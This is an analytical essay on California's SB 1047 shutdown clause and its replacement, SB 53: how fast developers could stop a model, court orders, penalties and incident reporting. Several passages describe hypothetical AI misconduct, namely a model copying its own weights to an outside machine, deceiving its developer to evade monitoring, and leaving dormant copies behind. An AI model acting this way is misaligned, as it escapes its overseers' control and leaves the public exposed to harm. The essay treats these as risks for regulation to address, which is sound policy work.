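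Little public evidence shows how long a large shutdown takes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the updated model flattered users and encouraged impulsive behaviour. The company finished the release on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which OpenAI says took around 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

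An outright shutdown should be faster than that replacement, because the developer would not have to keep the service working for its users. But the case suggests that a developer might need most of a day for an orderly withdrawal, even when it controls all the machines and has a replacement ready.

O'Brien and colleagues mention that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay in 16 hours and that Meta pulled Galactica, a model that made up facts, in three days. These figures seem to measure how long each product was public, so they are weak evidence of how long the technical work took. Neither product had been available long enough for many other businesses to depend on it.

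Some failures would be over before any of these withdrawals began. O'Brien, Ee and Williams cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software.

A court would probably have judged promptness by the circumstances. The bill required developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. If most large developers could stop their own servers within minutes, one that needed a day would have had to explain the delay. A court might have allowed more time for copies on a partner's machines, or for a staged shutdown that protected a hospital or an electricity grid. In the law's first years, however, courts would have had no established practice to compare a developer with.

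### Rehearsing the shutdown

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement describing the testing or other evaluation that supported it. Although the bill did not mention drills, these requirements would have given developers a reason to test their shutdown procedures.

The cheapest rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies, computing providers and government agencies hold such exercises regularly, so that staff remember the procedures and the lessons of earlier close calls. The hypothetical developer might discover that nobody has a current phone number for one of its cloud partners, but the exercise would not test whether the servers actually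 stop.

The developer would need to test a shutdown on live systems. It could shut down one data centre while the others handle customers' requests, measure how long that takes, and then do the same with a single region on each cloud platform. It could also cancel a small training run and search for any copies that were still active. Testing piece by piece would interrupt few customers, but it would not show whether everything could stop at once.

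ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an undated proposal from a campaign group, calls for a full test in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months, with punishment for companies that fail to take part. This would expose forgotten copies and dependencies that partial tests miss. Five minutes seems optimistic, though, given how long OpenAI took to replace one version of one model. Every business that relied on AI would also be interrupted on the same day.

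A rehearsal should also include the restart. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger, and that a hostile system might leave dormant copies behind. SB 1047's shutdown clause had no rule about restarting. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend a formal process, ideally with outside testers, before a developer puts a withdrawn model back into use.

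### Customers who depend on the model

The clause did not require developers to find customers a substitute for a model that was shut down. A developer without one would still have been slower to shut a model down, because doing so could stop other companies' products and perhaps endanger people. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses build on them, particularly if customers can move to a less cautious competitor. They recommend agreeing on fallbacks in advance, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and contacting safety-critical customers first in an emergency. They also advise making exceptions to any contractual promise of minimum service, so that a developer does not feel pressure to restore a dangerous model.

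In ITPro, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises businesses that use AI to list the models in their critical processes and who supplies them. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, recommends not depending on a single supplier. Guccione thinks small companies are the most exposed because they have less money to spend on alternatives.

Under SB 1047, a developer fully shutting down a covered model often could not have used the most convenient fallback, which is to move users to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. The earlier version would normally be a copy or derivative of the covered model, so the developer would have to shut it down too. The developer would need to offer its customers a model that was not a copy or derivative, and perhaps one from another company if a full shutdown meant stopping all its covered models.

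The duty to consider disruption to critical infrastructure would have made it more important for developers to know who relied on their models. A developer can identify the companies that pay for its API, but it may not know who uses the products they build. It knows even less about users on a platform like Bedrock, because AWS does not give model suppliers access to its logs or to customers' prompts. The developer could ask its cloud partners to identify hospitals, utilities and similar users in advance. Otherwise it might not learn which ones depended on the model until after shutting it down.

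### The operators of computing clusters

Section 22604(a)(6) placed a parallel duty on the operators of computing clusters. The bill had defined "full shutdown" in terms of models, but this section applied the phrase to a large customer's computing resources. This presumably required the operator to be able to cut off the machines, whatever models were on them, including models too small to be covered.

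An operator is well placed to do this because it knows which machines each customer rents, even if it cannot see what the customer is running. The bill also required operators to record each customer's identity, payment method and internet addresses. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale AI services run on clusters owned by cloud companies, which can therefore help identify the source of a problem and stop it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives the example of shutting down a data centre that a criminal is using for a large cyberattack.

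The operator provides a backup way to shut down the hypothetical developer's training run. If attackers had locked the developer out of its own accounts, or its managers refused to act, the operator could still cut off the machines without the developer's passwords or the model's cooperation.

The backup does not cover every copy. The developer runs its API on its own servers, so no separate operator can step in. If the defence agency ran its own cluster, it would have had no duty under the section, because the bill's definition of "person" excluded government bodies.

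The two duties might have left out models that run on cloud platforms. The operator's duty applied to models "under the customer's control". On a platform like Bedrock, the cloud company runs the model, the developer has no access to it, and the businesses that send it prompts do not control it either. If a court also decided that the developer did not control those copies, neither the developer nor the cloud company would have had a duty to be able to stop them. The cloud company could still stop them, but the bill would not have required it to prepare to do so.

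The section also did not say when an operator should use its shutdown capability. It did not require operators to consider critical infrastructure, as developers had to, although a cloud company could cause just as much disruption by cutting off a large customer. It also did not protect an operator that acted in good faith but was wrong. The operator would have had to rely on its contract with the customer, and a cautious one might have waited for the customer's permission or a court order. An operator that could cut off a dangerous model but chose not to would apparently still have complied with section 22604.

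## Whether SB 1047 let the state order a shutdown

SB 1047 gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law, and a judge could then have ordered the developer to stop. In a bad enough case, that order might have come close to a full shutdown. But the judge would have made that decision, and only after the attorney general produced evidence of a violation.

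### The attorney general, the agency and the board

The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 would have given the attorney general a good deal of information about each covered model. Developers would have had to submit redacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports, provide the unredacted versions on request, file annual statements of compliance, and report safety incidents. Employers could not have punished employees for telling the attorney general that they believed a model posed an unreasonable risk.

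SB 1047's reporting requirements would not have given the attorney general authority to order a shutdown. An attorney general who concluded from an incident report that a model had to be shut down could have asked the developer to do it or gone to court.

Earlier versions of the bill would have sent the safety documents to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported in August that legislators had dropped the division and that the documents would go to the attorney general instead. The February draft had also told the division to advise the attorney general on potential violations. The final text gave nobody that job, so the state's lawyers would have needed to find their own experts to judge whether a model was dangerous.

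The Government Operations Agency took over some of the division's work. It was to update the computing thresholds, write binding rules for auditors, and issue annual guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The guidance could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties, so the agency might have advised developers to be able to stop a model within an hour. But developers only had to consider the guidance, and the agency had no power to direct a particular company to do anything.

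The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. Its nine members would have included specialists in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Their expertise would have roughly suited a decision about an emergency shutdown, but the bill only gave them regulations and guidance to approve.

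Early drafts of the bill did more to prepare the governor for an emergency. The February version would have required the Frontier Model Division to describe the AI events likely to amount to a state of emergency, and the actions the governor could order after proclaiming one. An advisory committee would have advised the governor on when to proclaim one. These provisions created no new emergency powers and stated that the guidance would not limit the governor's authority. They could still have been useful, since a governor facing a runaway model would have had a list of options prepared in advance. The June committee redraft kept the provisions, but the final text dropped them along with the division. The final text left other laws in place, so the governor would have kept any existing emergency powers.

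### The developer's own shutdown conditions

SB 1047's most direct way to require a full shutdown was through the developer's own safety protocol. The protocol had to state the developer's conditions for a shutdown (section 22603(a)(3)(H)), and the developer had to implement the protocol as written (section 22603(a)(4)), so a developer that didn't shut down when its conditions were met would have broken the law.

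Suppose the hypothetical developer with three models promised in its protocol to shut down its current model if the model copied its own weights to an outside machine. The model does this, and the developer reports the incident but keeps selling access because its engineers think they have fixed the problem. The attorney general could have sued the developer for failing to follow its protocol, without having to persuade the judge that the shutdown conditions were sensible. The natural remedy would have been an order to shut down the model, as the developer had promised.

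The developer would have had a weak argument that it complied with section 22603(a) just by setting up the protocol, even though the section lists things to do "before beginning to initially train". The bill defined a protocol as a means of managing risks across a model's whole life cycle. It would also make little sense to require a plan for shutting down a finished model if the developer could ignore the plan as soon as training began.

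A more serious weakness is that developers wrote the shutdown conditions themselves, and the bill did not list any events that had to trigger a shutdown. The attorney general would have had much less to enforce against a company that promised to shut down "if senior management determines that the risk has become unacceptable" than against a cautious company that named specific warning signs. This gave developers a perverse incentive to be vague, though the bill contained some protection against it. The protocol had to state its compliance requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check them. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A vague protocol would have looked inadequate if most large companies had named specific triggers.

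A developer could also change its shutdown conditions without approval from anyone outside the company. It would have had to follow the procedure for changes set out in its protocol, then publish the new version and send it to the attorney general within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore have loosened a condition during an emergency and told the state up to a month later, though a judge would probably have viewed that with suspicion.

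### The ban on using or releasing a dangerous model

Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer, regardless of what it had promised, from making a covered model or derivative available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer itself could use such a model only for work exclusively related to training or reasonably evaluating the model, or to complying with the law.

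Earlier drafts stated the ban less clearly, telling developers to "refrain from initiating" commercial, public or widespread use of such a model. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a dictionary that defined "refrain" as merely holding back, often from a passing impulse. Under that definition, a developer arguably only had to try its best not to release the model. That reading seems strained, but the committee's flat prohibition removed the doubt. It also dropped the word "initiating", which better described a decision to launch a model than a decision to keep one running.

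Because of that second change, the final wording would have required a developer that discovered a grave danger a year after release to withdraw the model or make it safer. Continuing to offer the model unchanged would have violated section 22603(c).

Section 22603(c) would have ended the model's public service and most internal use, including agents that staff used for ordinary programming. But it let the developer keep training and testing the model, so withdrawing the model would not necessarily have been a full shutdown. The February draft had separately told developers not to start training if an unreasonable risk remained. The June redraft replaced that rule with a duty to take other reasonable measures against such risks, so to stop a dangerous training run, the attorney general would have had to rely on that looser duty or on the developer's protocol.

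| Violation | What the attorney general would have had to show | What a judge might have ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the protocol's shutdown conditions | The conditions had arisen and the developer carried on | A full shutdown, as the protocol described |
| Using or offering a model that was too dangerous | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | An end to public, commercial and most internal use |
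| Having no shutdown capability | The developer could not promptly stop everything it controlled | Building the capability, and perhaps a halt until it worked |

### Getting an injunction

Proving one of these violations would not have been enough for an injunction. In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". Judges may be more willing to presume harm to the public when a statute expressly lets the government ask for an injunction, as SB 1047 would have.

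The difficulty of getting a shutdown order would have depended on the violation. An attorney general who could show an unreasonable risk of mass casualties would have had little trouble showing irreparable injury. Showing the risk would have been harder, particularly for a model that had not yet hurt anyone. Much of the evidence would have come from the developer, whose annual statement had to assess the critical harms its model might cause. The bill expressly gave the attorney general access to the developer's protocol and audit report, but not to the detailed records of safety tests that the developer had to keep.

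The attorney general would also have had to show that none of the exceptions in the definition of critical harm applied. One exception covered harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer accused of offering a model that helped people make weapons would surely have argued that the model's answers were already in textbooks.

A developer's failure to follow its own safety protocol would have been easier to prove but might not have posed much danger. If a developer had set a very low threshold for shutdown and then ignored it, a judge could have found a violation and still refused to order a shutdown because the model seemed safe.

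SB 1047 had no fast procedure of its own, so in an emergency the attorney general would have asked for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within hours. The preparation would probably have taken longer than the hearing. A developer had up to 72 hours after learning of an incident to report it, so the attorney general might not have heard about it until three days later. The state's lawyers would then have needed to understand what had happened, find an expert and write the application. An official with the power to order a shutdown would also have had to learn of the danger, but could have acted without first convincing a judge.

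The duty to be able to shut down a model would have made a judge's shutdown order much more useful. A developer with a tested way to stop its model could have obeyed within minutes or hours, and could hardly have told the court that compliance was impossible.

A shutdown order would have been harder to direct at a cloud company. The bill apparently did not require cluster operators to use their shutdown capability, so it would have given the attorney general no basis for suing one that refused. The developer was the better target, because a judge could have ordered it to give its cloud partners the necessary instructions.

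### The remedies that earlier drafts named

The February draft of SB 1047 let a court order "deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model". It also listed "an order for the full shutdown of a covered model" among the other relief a court could award. Both remedies remained in the California Legislature's version of 16 April and in the Assembly committee's summary for its June hearing.

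Business groups objected to model deletion. In April, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's advocacy site, listed it among the bill's "excessively harsh penalties". The bill treated deletion as a way to prevent harm rather than as a penalty, but that distinction might not have mattered to a company that had spent $100 million training a model.

By June, Wiener had agreed to rework the enforcement provisions with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The amendments announced on 15 August removed the two remedies. FastDemocracy's legislative history shows that a committee approved the bill "as amended" that day and that the Assembly amended the text on 19 August. According to Calvin's overview, the bill "no longer explicitly calls out full shutdown or deletion as remedies".

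| | February and April drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Order for a full shutdown | Named | Not named |
| Deletion of the weights | Named | Not named |
| Injunction | Only in response to harm or imminent risk | No condition in the bill itself |
| Civil penalty for a developer | For any violation | Only if the violation caused specified harm or posed an imminent risk |
| Basis of the penalty | Cost of developing the model, excluding labour | Market price of the computing power used in training |

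In February, the bill's own rules allowed penalties for any violation but injunctions only in cases of harm or imminent risk. The amendments reversed this, so the final text restricted penalties to those cases and allowed injunctions for any violation. Calvin described the change to injunctions as bringing the bill closer to ordinary California law, which still required a threat of irreparable injury.

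The old restriction may not have applied to shutdown orders. In the February and April texts, it covered only the paragraph on injunctions and deletion, while the shutdown order was in the next paragraph, without any condition. The Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly committee summarised the restriction as applying to all of these remedies. The drafters probably meant that, but a literal reader could have concluded that a court needed less justification to shut down a model than to impose a milder restraint on its developer.

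The attorney general would probably have had the better argument if a developer had disputed a court's power to order a full shutdown after August. The final text allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", and it told courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer would have answered that legislators had considered shutdown orders and taken them out. But legislators kept the general wording, which had listed a shutdown order only as an example, and injunctions are meant to stop dangerous conduct.

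A judge would have been less likely to order deletion before a trial, because deletion is irreversible and stopping the model would usually have removed the immediate danger. The attorney general would have needed to explain why even keeping the file was unsafe, perhaps because thieves had already broken into the developer's systems once.

An earlier version of SB 1047 let the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner sue, according to a digest on Plural Policy. The final text let only the attorney general bring the bill's general civil action. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for protection, but not for an order against the model.

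### What a violation would have cost

SB 1047 would have capped a developer's civil penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. Courts would have calculated that cost using average cloud prices at the time of training. For a model that took $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

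The maximum penalty might have been much lower for a company that had fine-tuned somebody else's model. At the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, it might have been only about $1 million for a first violation. The bill did not say whether the calculation should also include the cost of the original training.

These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or if it constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so in principle a few thousand dollars of property damage would have been enough. The bill also gave a starting date of 1 January 2026, although its punctuation leaves some doubt about whether the date applied to every kind of harm or only to imminent risks.

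A developer would therefore not have faced civil penalties solely for lacking a shutdown capability. The attorney general could have asked a court to declare that the developer was breaking the law and to award legal fees. The court could also have issued an injunction requiring the developer to build the capability, but only if its absence threatened irreparable injury. The attorney general might have argued that running a very powerful model without a shutdown capability was itself an imminent threat to public safety. That argument might have worked for a model with known dangerous abilities and a record of misbehaviour. It would have been much harder to make for a model that had passed its tests, because the danger would not have been imminent.

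The developer would still have had reasons to comply. An auditor would probably have noticed the gap, and the developer would have had to publish the audit report, with limited redactions. The August amendments removed the threat of perjury from the annual statement of compliance, but according to Calvin's overview, existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied.

The cost to a developer would have risen sharply if its model had caused damage. Suppose a model started damaging other companies' systems, and its developer needed two days to stop it because the company had never built a proper shutdown mechanism. The attorney general could have argued that the violation caused the damage that a prompt shutdown would have prevented. Besides the penalty, the bill allowed uncapped monetary damages, and punitive damages for sufficiently bad conduct. If the delay caused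 $500 million of damage, a $10 million penalty would have been a small part of the total. The developer could not have used contracts to shift this liability to customers, and a court could have disregarded a corporate structure that the developer had set up purposely and unreasonably to avoid it.

Operators of computing clusters would have faced much lower maximum penalties than developers: $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. To a company renting out machines for a $100 million training run, $50,000 is a trivial expense. But an operator without a shutdown capability could have had to pay a penalty immediately, while a developer without one could not until there was harm or an imminent risk. There is no obvious reason for the difference, and it may have been an accident of the August amendments, which limited the penalties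 for developers.

### Models under federal contract

The exception for federal contracts would have limited what the attorney general could ask a court to stop. It would have suspended the requirements of section 22603 to the extent that they strictly conflicted with such a contract. Those requirements included the shutdown capability duty, the ban on dangerous models and the duty to follow the protocol.

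If the hypothetical developer had promised the defence agency uninterrupted service, the attorney general could not have used section 22603 to make it break that promise. An order based on the protocol's shutdown conditions would have had to exclude the agency's copy, even if the developer had promised in the protocol to stop everything. The order could still have covered the public API.

The case is harder if a contract makes a general promise of reliable service and does not mention emergencies. The developer could have claimed a strict conflict, and the attorney general could have replied that no sensible contract requires a company to keep running a model that threatens mass casualties. A judge might have had to settle this within the few hours available for a temporary restraining order, possibly without seeing the contract if its terms were classified.

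## The veto of September 2024 and California's replacement law, SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a month after it passed. He objected to how the bill selected models for regulation and to the evidence behind it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) summarised the bill's demands as "certain safeguards and policies" and a new state board, and did not mention shutdown, published weights or court orders. On 29 September 2025 he signed a replacement, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut down a model.

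### The governor's reasons

The governor's main complaint was that SB 1047 regulated models by their size. It covered only the most expensive ones, and he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, in which case the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it held large models to strict standards even for trivial tasks. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

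Newsom's complaint about size also applies to the shutdown clause, which did not cover dangerous models that were cheap to train. That is a reason to cover more models, but Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation, so it is hard to tell whether he wanted the bill to cover more models or to require less of developers.

Newsom's complaint about context applies poorly to the shutdown clause. The same model may write recipes for one customer and schedule operations for a hospital, and a developer that stops its servers stops both uses. A duty to be able to stop the whole model therefore can't easily vary with the use. The clause was also one of the few parts of SB 1047 that did account for how people used a model, because it required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

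For evidence about AI's risks, Newsom pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing and to his own administration's studies of how AI might threaten California's infrastructure. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance. Newsom didn't explain what findings would have justified a stricter law.

Despite the veto, Newsom agreed with Wiener on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors must face clear and enforceable consequences. He also thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His silence on the shutdown clause doesn't prove that he approved of it, because a veto message need not list every objection. But none of his stated reasons ruled out a similar clause in a later bill, and in 2026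 his office returned to the idea.

### The supporters' answer

Wiener replied in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He accused the governor of arguing both that the bill did too little and that it went too far. He said that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill, so any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". He said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend it.

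The last point seems to me the strongest of the three, except that the governor may not have wanted an amended version either.

 

The objections that a bill covers the wrong models and that it requires too much of them do not strictly contradict each other. Support from eminent researchers is also different from the analysis of trends that the governor had asked for.

Wiener also argued that the veto left companies with only voluntary commitments, which nobody can enforce. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) blamed companies that wanted to be accountable to no one. The bill also had some support in the AI industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the final version imperfect but "a promising first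 step", as quoted by KQED.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied to Newsom's veto message line by line. He wrote that the "safeguards and policies" mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. That fairly describes the safety protocol, but the shutdown clause also required developers to build a shutdown capability, whatever their policy was. SB 53 kept most of what thezvi described but left out the shutdown capability.

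### The expert report of June 2025

When he announced the veto, the governor said he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other experts, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li later led a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

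The experts argued for transparency because developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, quotes their comparison with the tobacco industry, which kept its internal research on the risks of smoking from the public. The experts wanted AI developers to disclose their risk assessments and the measures they took in response. They also recommended assessments by outsiders, because developers themselves may not understand the risks.

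In a letter quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 53's sponsors matched the bill to four of the experts' recommendations: disclosing how developers manage risks, disclosing the results of tests before release, collecting incident reports, and protecting whistleblowers. None of the four concerns the ability to stop a model. The sponsors also acknowledged that the experts had not endorsed any particular bill.

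The report described the evidence for some severe risks, including loss of control, as unclear but growing. That is a good reason to collect more information before imposing detailed rules, but a weaker reason to leave out a shutdown capability, which is most useful if the evidence arrives too late. Legislators can learn from incident reports that a danger is real, but the reports don't help a developer stop the model that caused the incident.

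The experts also addressed the governor's complaint about size. They concluded that computing power thresholds, if a law used them at all, might work best as an "initial filter" for deciding which companies deserved closer attention. They wanted policymakers to be able to change the thresholds, and to replace computing power as the measure if it stopped working.

### A disclosure about shutdown that did not survive

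For a time, SB 53 mentioned shutdown. At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring a developer to state in its published protocol "whether the large developer has the ability to promptly shut down copies" of models that it owned and controlled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that this was only a disclosure requirement. A developer without the ability could have complied by saying so. The committee limited the disclosure to models under the developer's control because nobody can shut down an open-weight model completely.

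Even this modest requirement, which a developer could have met with one honest sentence, would have been useful. Customers and journalists could have compared the developers' answers, and few companies would have wanted to publish a "no". A company that falsely answered "yes" would have broken the bill's ban on misleading statements about how it managed catastrophic risk.

The enacted law has no such requirement. By 5 September, legislators had replaced the protocol, which had to describe a list of procedures "in specific detail", with a framework describing how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows the old wording struck out beside the new. According to a California Legislature analysis, other late changes removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue at which a company counted as a large developer from $100 million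 to $500 million. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called SB 53 a "light-touch" bill in July, and in September the committee described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it gives no one the power to order a shutdown, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law keeps some of the provisions that accompanied SB 1047's shutdown clause.

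| SB 1047 provision | In SB 53 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly | Dropped | No duty to be able to stop training or a finished model |
| Consider critical infrastructure during a shutdown | Dropped | No equivalent |
| Describe the conditions for a full shutdown | Weakened | Describe the approach to critical safety incidents, with no need to mention shutdown |
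| Follow the published safety plan | Kept | A large developer must comply with its own framework |
| Don't use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped | No equivalent |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Weakened | Usually 15 days, and for fewer kinds of incident |
| Annual outside audit | Dropped | Developers describe how they use outside assessors |
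| Cluster operators must be able to cut off large customers | Dropped | No duties on cluster operators |
| Attorney general may seek an injunction | Dropped | The law gives the attorney general only a suit for civil penalties |
| Exception for conflicting federal contracts | Kept | Now applies to the whole law |

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. This is SB 1047's main computing threshold without the $100 million cost condition. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

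Although the governor had objected to regulating models by size, he signed a law that considers the size of both the model and the company. SB 53 also doesn't vary its duties according to where people use a model. It is harder to update than SB 1047 would have been, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature has to pass them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing thresholds by regulation from 2027. The veto message therefore doesn't explain well why one bill failed and the other succeeded. A likelier explanation is that SB 53 demands much less of developers, so a crude threshold matters less.

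### The framework and its section on incidents

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, and protects unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight.

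The eighth subject, "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", is the closest to shutdown. The law doesn't require a plan to explain when the company would withdraw a model, who would decide or how engineers would stop it, though a sensible plan would. A company could plan to investigate, notify the authorities and adjust its filters without committing to stop a model. The July version would at least have required a developer to state what steps it would take, whom it would notify and how soon.

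Before releasing a new model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The law doesn't require the report to explain how the developer could withdraw the model.

### Which incidents count, and how soon developers must report them

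The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

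The fourth kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model would contribute in one of a few specified ways, such as helping with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

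Legislators narrowed this list after July. The earlier version included any theft of weights, even if no one was hurt, and a loss of control that damaged only property. The enacted law does not define "loss of control", but its requirement of death or injury excludes most cases in which a definition would matter.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to report within 72 hours that a model had copied its own weights to an outside machine, if the copying demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the copying is not reportable as a theft or a loss of control until someone has been injured. The developer would have to report it earlier only if the model had also deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes. If the model copied itself openly and no one was injured, the developer might not have to report it.

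A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the July analysis, the police could respond faster than the attorney general, who was then due to receive the reports.

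The 24-hour rule has a gap. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and a loss of control counts as one only once it has caused death or injury. If a model is out of control and about to hurt people for the first time, the developer may have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone, unless the model has also deceived the developer. Legislators probably did not intend this, since a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt.

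The report must give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to disclose whether the developer has stopped the model. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 doesn't authorise the office to give the developer instructions, so an official who wanted the model stopped would have to persuade the company or rely on another law.

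### Penalties and the attorney general

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only against large frontier developers. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. A court can impose one on a developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the law's penalty section doesn't apply to them.

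SB 53 is stricter than the vetoed bill in one respect, because the attorney general can enforce it before anything has gone wrong. SB 1047 tied civil penalties against developers to harm or imminent risk, except for whistleblower violations. But SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, compared with the $10 million that SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving a model trained with $100 million of computing power. SB 53 also "does not impose downstream liability" on developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, so it gives victims no new claim against a developer that was slow to stop a model.

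The state Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job the final law gives to the Office of Emergency Services. The department would have to win about two maximum penalties a year to recover the full $2 million.

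SB 53 doesn't mention injunctions against a dangerous model, but it preserves remedies under other laws. The attorney general might therefore turn to California's unfair competition law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices, and argue that a developer that breaks its own framework is acting unlawfully. The developer would reply that legislators chose a penalty as the remedy and left out the injunctions that SB 1047 offered. It is hard to predict which side would win, and leaving the question open until an emergency would be risky.

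### Promises in the published frameworks

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out a plan for complying with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and describes how the company would respond to a safety incident.

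Anthropic praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. That flexibility extends to shutdown, since each developer decides whether to promise to withdraw a model and under what conditions.

If a developer does make such a promise in its framework, the promise becomes a legal obligation. Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill that developers would have to keep the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. Under SB 53 itself, those penalties are the only consequence of breaking a commitment. If a company broke a promise to shut down any model that copied its own weights, the attorney general could use SB 53 to seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but not the court order that SB 1047 would have allowed. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $1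 million about every 18 hours.

The attorney general could try to multiply the penalty by counting each day of operation as a separate violation, which the law doesn't explicitly allow or forbid. Bad publicity might also cost the company more than the fine. But a company that expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a shutdown would have a strong financial reason to keep the model running.

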